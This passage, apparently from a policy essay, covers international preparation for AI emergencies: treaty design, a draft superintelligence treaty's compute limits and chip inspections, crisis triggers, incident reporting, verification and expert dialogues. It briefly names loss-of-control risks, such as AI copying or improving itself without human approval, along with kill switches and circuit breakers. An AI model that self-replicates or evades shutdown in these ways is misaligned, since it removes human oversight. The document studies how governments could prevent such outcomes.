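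Mengesha has applied experiments of this kind to AI, and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location of the threshold or the consequences of crossing it are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg found that only uncertainty about the location had this effect. Their finding suggests that governments could cooperate to prevent an AI disaster without first agreeing on how bad it would be.

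A student game is a rough guide to world politics. The players were equals, the loss affected all of them, and nobody could gain by crossing the threshold. A country, however, might gain a great deal from building a dangerous model first. But governments also meet repeatedly and can punish one another, and only two of them control most frontier development, which could make cooperation easier than it was in the game.

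Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that change what countries gain by joining, rather than waiting for better science. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a treaty on oil tankers relied on technical standards that became more valuable as more countries adopted them. An AI agreement could likewise reserve the best chips for its members, or let a company that passed one recognised set of tests sell its model in every member country. It would need some such incentive because a threshold set by diplomats lacks the natural penalty that made the students cooperate. A country whose model exceeds an agreed score faces no penalty unless other countries impose one.

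### Off-the-shelf agreements

The last part of the Chatham House paper gives the most detailed plan for preparing for a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle the core of an agreement beforehand, with separate modules for different sectors and kinds of harm, so that governments can adopt the modules that suit the crisis they face. They also want the agreement to rely on existing enforcement bodies, because new ones would take too long to build.

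Some preparation needs no treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis procedures to market shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders. Neither step would require the United States or China to vote on AI safety as a whole, although both governments could still obstruct the work.

A complete draft treaty on the most dangerous systems has existed since 2025. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China, which might last for decades. It would work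 as follows:

- The agreement would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free.
- Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments would track new chips from the factory, and inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.
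- Governments would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the inspections. They would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.
- An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states.

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on training new ones is very strict. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. Because experiments haven't shown what scale is dangerous, Scher and colleagues set the limit well below any likely threshold. That is a sensible way to avoid a disaster, but it means governments would have to give up more by signing.

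Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries would give up useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. They also accept that the political will doesn't exist. China's participation matters because, they estimate, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

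The draft is useful mainly as a worked example. It shows that definitions, limits and inspection rules can be written in advance, so a government that suddenly wanted a halt would have a text to start from. But it isn't yet an off-the-shelf agreement in Wilkinson and colleagues' sense, because no states have settled its core terms, and officials would still have to negotiate them. The Kigali Amendment, by contrast, had governments behind it for years before its adoption.

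### Triggers and review clauses

Triggers let governments make part of the decision in advance, so that in an emergency they only have to establish whether a model or an incident has met the agreed condition. Chatham House recommends that each government prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from a company quickly, restrict a system for a limited time and alert other countries. Courts would have to review the use of these powers, because officials could abuse them in an emergency.

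Triggers can depend on an incident or on a capability. An incident, such as an AI agent entering a foreign government's network, is comparatively easy to recognise once reported, but some harm may already have occurred. A capability trigger could work earlier, but it brings back the problem of uncertain thresholds. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action. Developers' published thresholds differ a good deal, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them.

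AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued by three civil society groups on 24 September during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Governments could act on this proposal before any harm occurred, because it concerns what AI can do, but the limit would be hard to define. Developers already use AI in much of their work, including the supervision of other models, and there is no obvious point at which assistance becomes self-improvement. Negotiators would have to choose a measurable threshold, such as the share of research that runs without human approval, and companies would have reasons to stay just below it.

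If a trigger is too sensitive, repeated false alarms will make officials ignore it and companies demand a looser one, while a trigger that isn't sensitive enough lets harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha adds that companies prefer vague commitments because precise ones limit what managers can do when a competitor moves ahead.

Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. An authority would describe possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts in the plans before an emergency. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised. The register would be easier to negotiate than a common threshold because members could disagree about the danger and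 still learn what the others intended to do. However, a company could file a plan it could not carry out, so the authority would also need to run drills.

Governments can also prepare abilities that would be useful in many emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues assessed such abilities against scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and seizures of power. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies they considered, so a government could start on both without first settling how likely each disaster is. The ranking is tentative because the team had assessed only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two people rating each.

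The rules of official planning can exclude AI risks. Britain's national security risk assessment omits new risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. A government that follows such a rule will have no plan for a danger until it is close and judged likely enough to include.

Review clauses take effect even if no trigger has been met. The Montreal Protocol's clause worked well, but its four-year interval would be much too long for frontier AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest repeating the planning process whenever conditions reach agreed signposts, which combines a review with a trigger. When reviews fail, it is usually because everyone attends and nothing changes. Negotiators could guard against this by making a limit tighten or a testing duty continue by default unless the parties vote to stop it. Some governments would resist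 such a clause from the start.

### Institutes, incident reports and verification

Someone has to decide whether an incident is serious and advise political leaders on how to respond. Chatham House wants AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, with secure funding and staff close to the centre of government. The institutes' international network could send teams of specialists across borders, as the WHO does during outbreaks. Wilkinson and colleagues would begin with allies that already share intelligence, because those countries trust one another.

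That is the quickest way to start, but it leaves out China, and a team of American allies would have little chance of entering a Chinese data centre or convincing the Chinese government of its findings. Companies may also be less willing to volunteer their problems to an institute that can order them to shut down a model. It would help if the institute gave technical advice and another agency issued the orders. Even with a formal mandate, other countries will not believe an institute if leaders can remove its staff or suppress its results.

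Incident reporting is easier to arrange. Chatham House recommends emergency lines from companies to governments, and anonymous or combined reports where firms fear that disclosure would help competitors. Other fields offer models. Mengesha points out that the International Health Regulations set time limits for reporting outbreaks, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue over how to describe an incident during an emergency.

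The signatories of the Paris declaration of November 2026, published by Government.nl, accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier AI alone. Reporting is the most direct way to act on that. But it can fail if companies fear lawsuits, governments classify every report, or a report reveals a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has fixed it. A workable system would probably send urgent technical details to a small group and publish a summary later.

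A report does little good if nobody can stop the system. Chatham House therefore asks developers to build in circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and "kill switches", which shut it down. These can work on a company's own computers, but they offer little protection once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights and can run it without the switch.

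Strict limits would also need verification, because each side would expect the other to cheat. Counting and inspecting chips is the most promising method, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few factories can make. Chip inspections might partly avoid China's objection to showing outsiders its model weights, depending on what the inspectors had to see. But more efficient training would let a country that cheated do more with fewer chips, and chips that can reliably report their use don't yet exist in large numbers.

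Rivals could develop these methods together before they agree on any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research that would not give away secrets, strengthen a rival's AI or create openings for sabotage. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols were the most suitable subjects. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent during the Cold War by testing ways to verify nuclear limits together. Such joint research would make a later agreement easier to sign without committing anyone to it.

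### Experts who keep meeting

Official talks between the United States and China lapsed after 2024, but scientists from the two countries continued to meet. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and that since 2017 the foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers have most often been from China. Even so, most American safety research has no foreign co-author.

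The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West since October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, ministers at the Seoul summit described severe risks in similar terms. The scientists may have influenced them, though many other experts were making the same points. The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025, when no official AI dialogue was under way.

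The Singapore Consensus is broader and closer to industry. Singapore's government held the first meeting in April 2025, during the American–Chinese tariff war, and a second in May 2026. The resulting report, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and a research academy attached to the Chinese government also contributed. The list of contributors includes nobody from the American government's testing centre.

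The 2026 edition sets priorities for research on assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them after release and helping society withstand failures. It calls for practical thresholds for what counts as unacceptable help with biological and chemical weapons, clear red lines on loss of control and shared reports of serious cyber incidents. A companion report gives ten principles for AI agents, including that an agent should have no more access than its task requires and that people must be able to interrupt it.

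Bengio and colleagues say that the consensus is a scientific document, not a policy one. This probably explains why competitors and rival countries could contribute, but it also means that nobody has to follow the consensus. The report says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better research must come with stronger incentives and accountability.

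Expert meetings are therefore useful for keeping proposals current and maintaining personal contacts, but they are a poor substitute for government decisions. They work best when officials act on what the experts have prepared, as may have happened with the American–Chinese incident channel. Either government could disrupt them by refusing visas, restricting research exchanges or treating a shared test as a leak of secrets. Scientists who agree in Singapore may also have little influence at home.

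### Stale texts, rushed rules and blame

One objection to drafting agreements in advance is that AI changes too fast for a draft to stay useful. The superintelligence treaty is open to this criticism because developers keep finding more efficient methods. A model trained just below the treaty's limits would therefore be more capable with each year that governments delayed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and let the parties change the limits during negotiations and afterwards.

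It is best to separate the terms of a draft agreement that will change quickly from those that won't. A duty to warn an affected country within a day, with a named office at each end, could stay the same for a decade. A limit on computing power belongs in an annex that experts revise every year, much as the Singapore group updates its research priorities. Drafts also need regular review. The guidelines that negotiators used after Chernobyl were only one and two years old, which must have made them easier to adapt. A text that officials wrote and forgot would be less helpful, and could even lead them to overestimate how ready they were.

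Governments in a hurry may also write bad rules, because they model them too closely on the last disaster. Plans made in advance can have the same flaw, as two examples from Mengesha and colleagues show. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the federal emergency agency used for national planning involved terrorism, which distorted the list of abilities the country was thought to need. Drafting rules early gives people time to find such mistakes, but only helps if they test the draft against several different disasters.

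Rushed negotiations also favour whoever is already involved. Chatham House recommends helping poorer countries build technical teams before a crisis, and giving countries such as India, Singapore and Switzerland a role as hosts and intermediaries. Involving more countries would slow drafting, but that delay is much easier to accept before a crisis than during one. Emergency rules could also have an expiry date, so that governments have to defend them again once they know more. The drawback is that a sound rule might expire just as the public loses interest.

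The objection about rivalry is the hardest to answer. A disaster could convince each country that it needs stronger AI to defend itself, or that the other country caused the harm. In the opening illustration, suppose a shock triples the government's estimate of the danger from 4% to 12%. If fear of the rival also triples the loss from restraint, from 15 to 45, the government signs only if its estimate is above 15%, so it still refuses. A crisis brings agreement only if it raises the perceived danger by a larger factor than the loss from restraint.

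Preparation can reduce the second effect somewhat. Wilkinson and colleagues propose joint investigations, independent evidence about the cause, private channels between officials, and exercises in which governments practise explaining a crisis as a common threat. They cite a joint statement by Britain and the EU in December 2024 that blamed Russia for a cyber threat. The example is only partly encouraging, because it involved allies accusing an adversary. American and Chinese investigators would have to establish the facts together even though each government had reasons to hide some of them. The two governments could agree now on which records a company must keep and who may examine them after an incident, but their public commitment to an incident channel includes neither.
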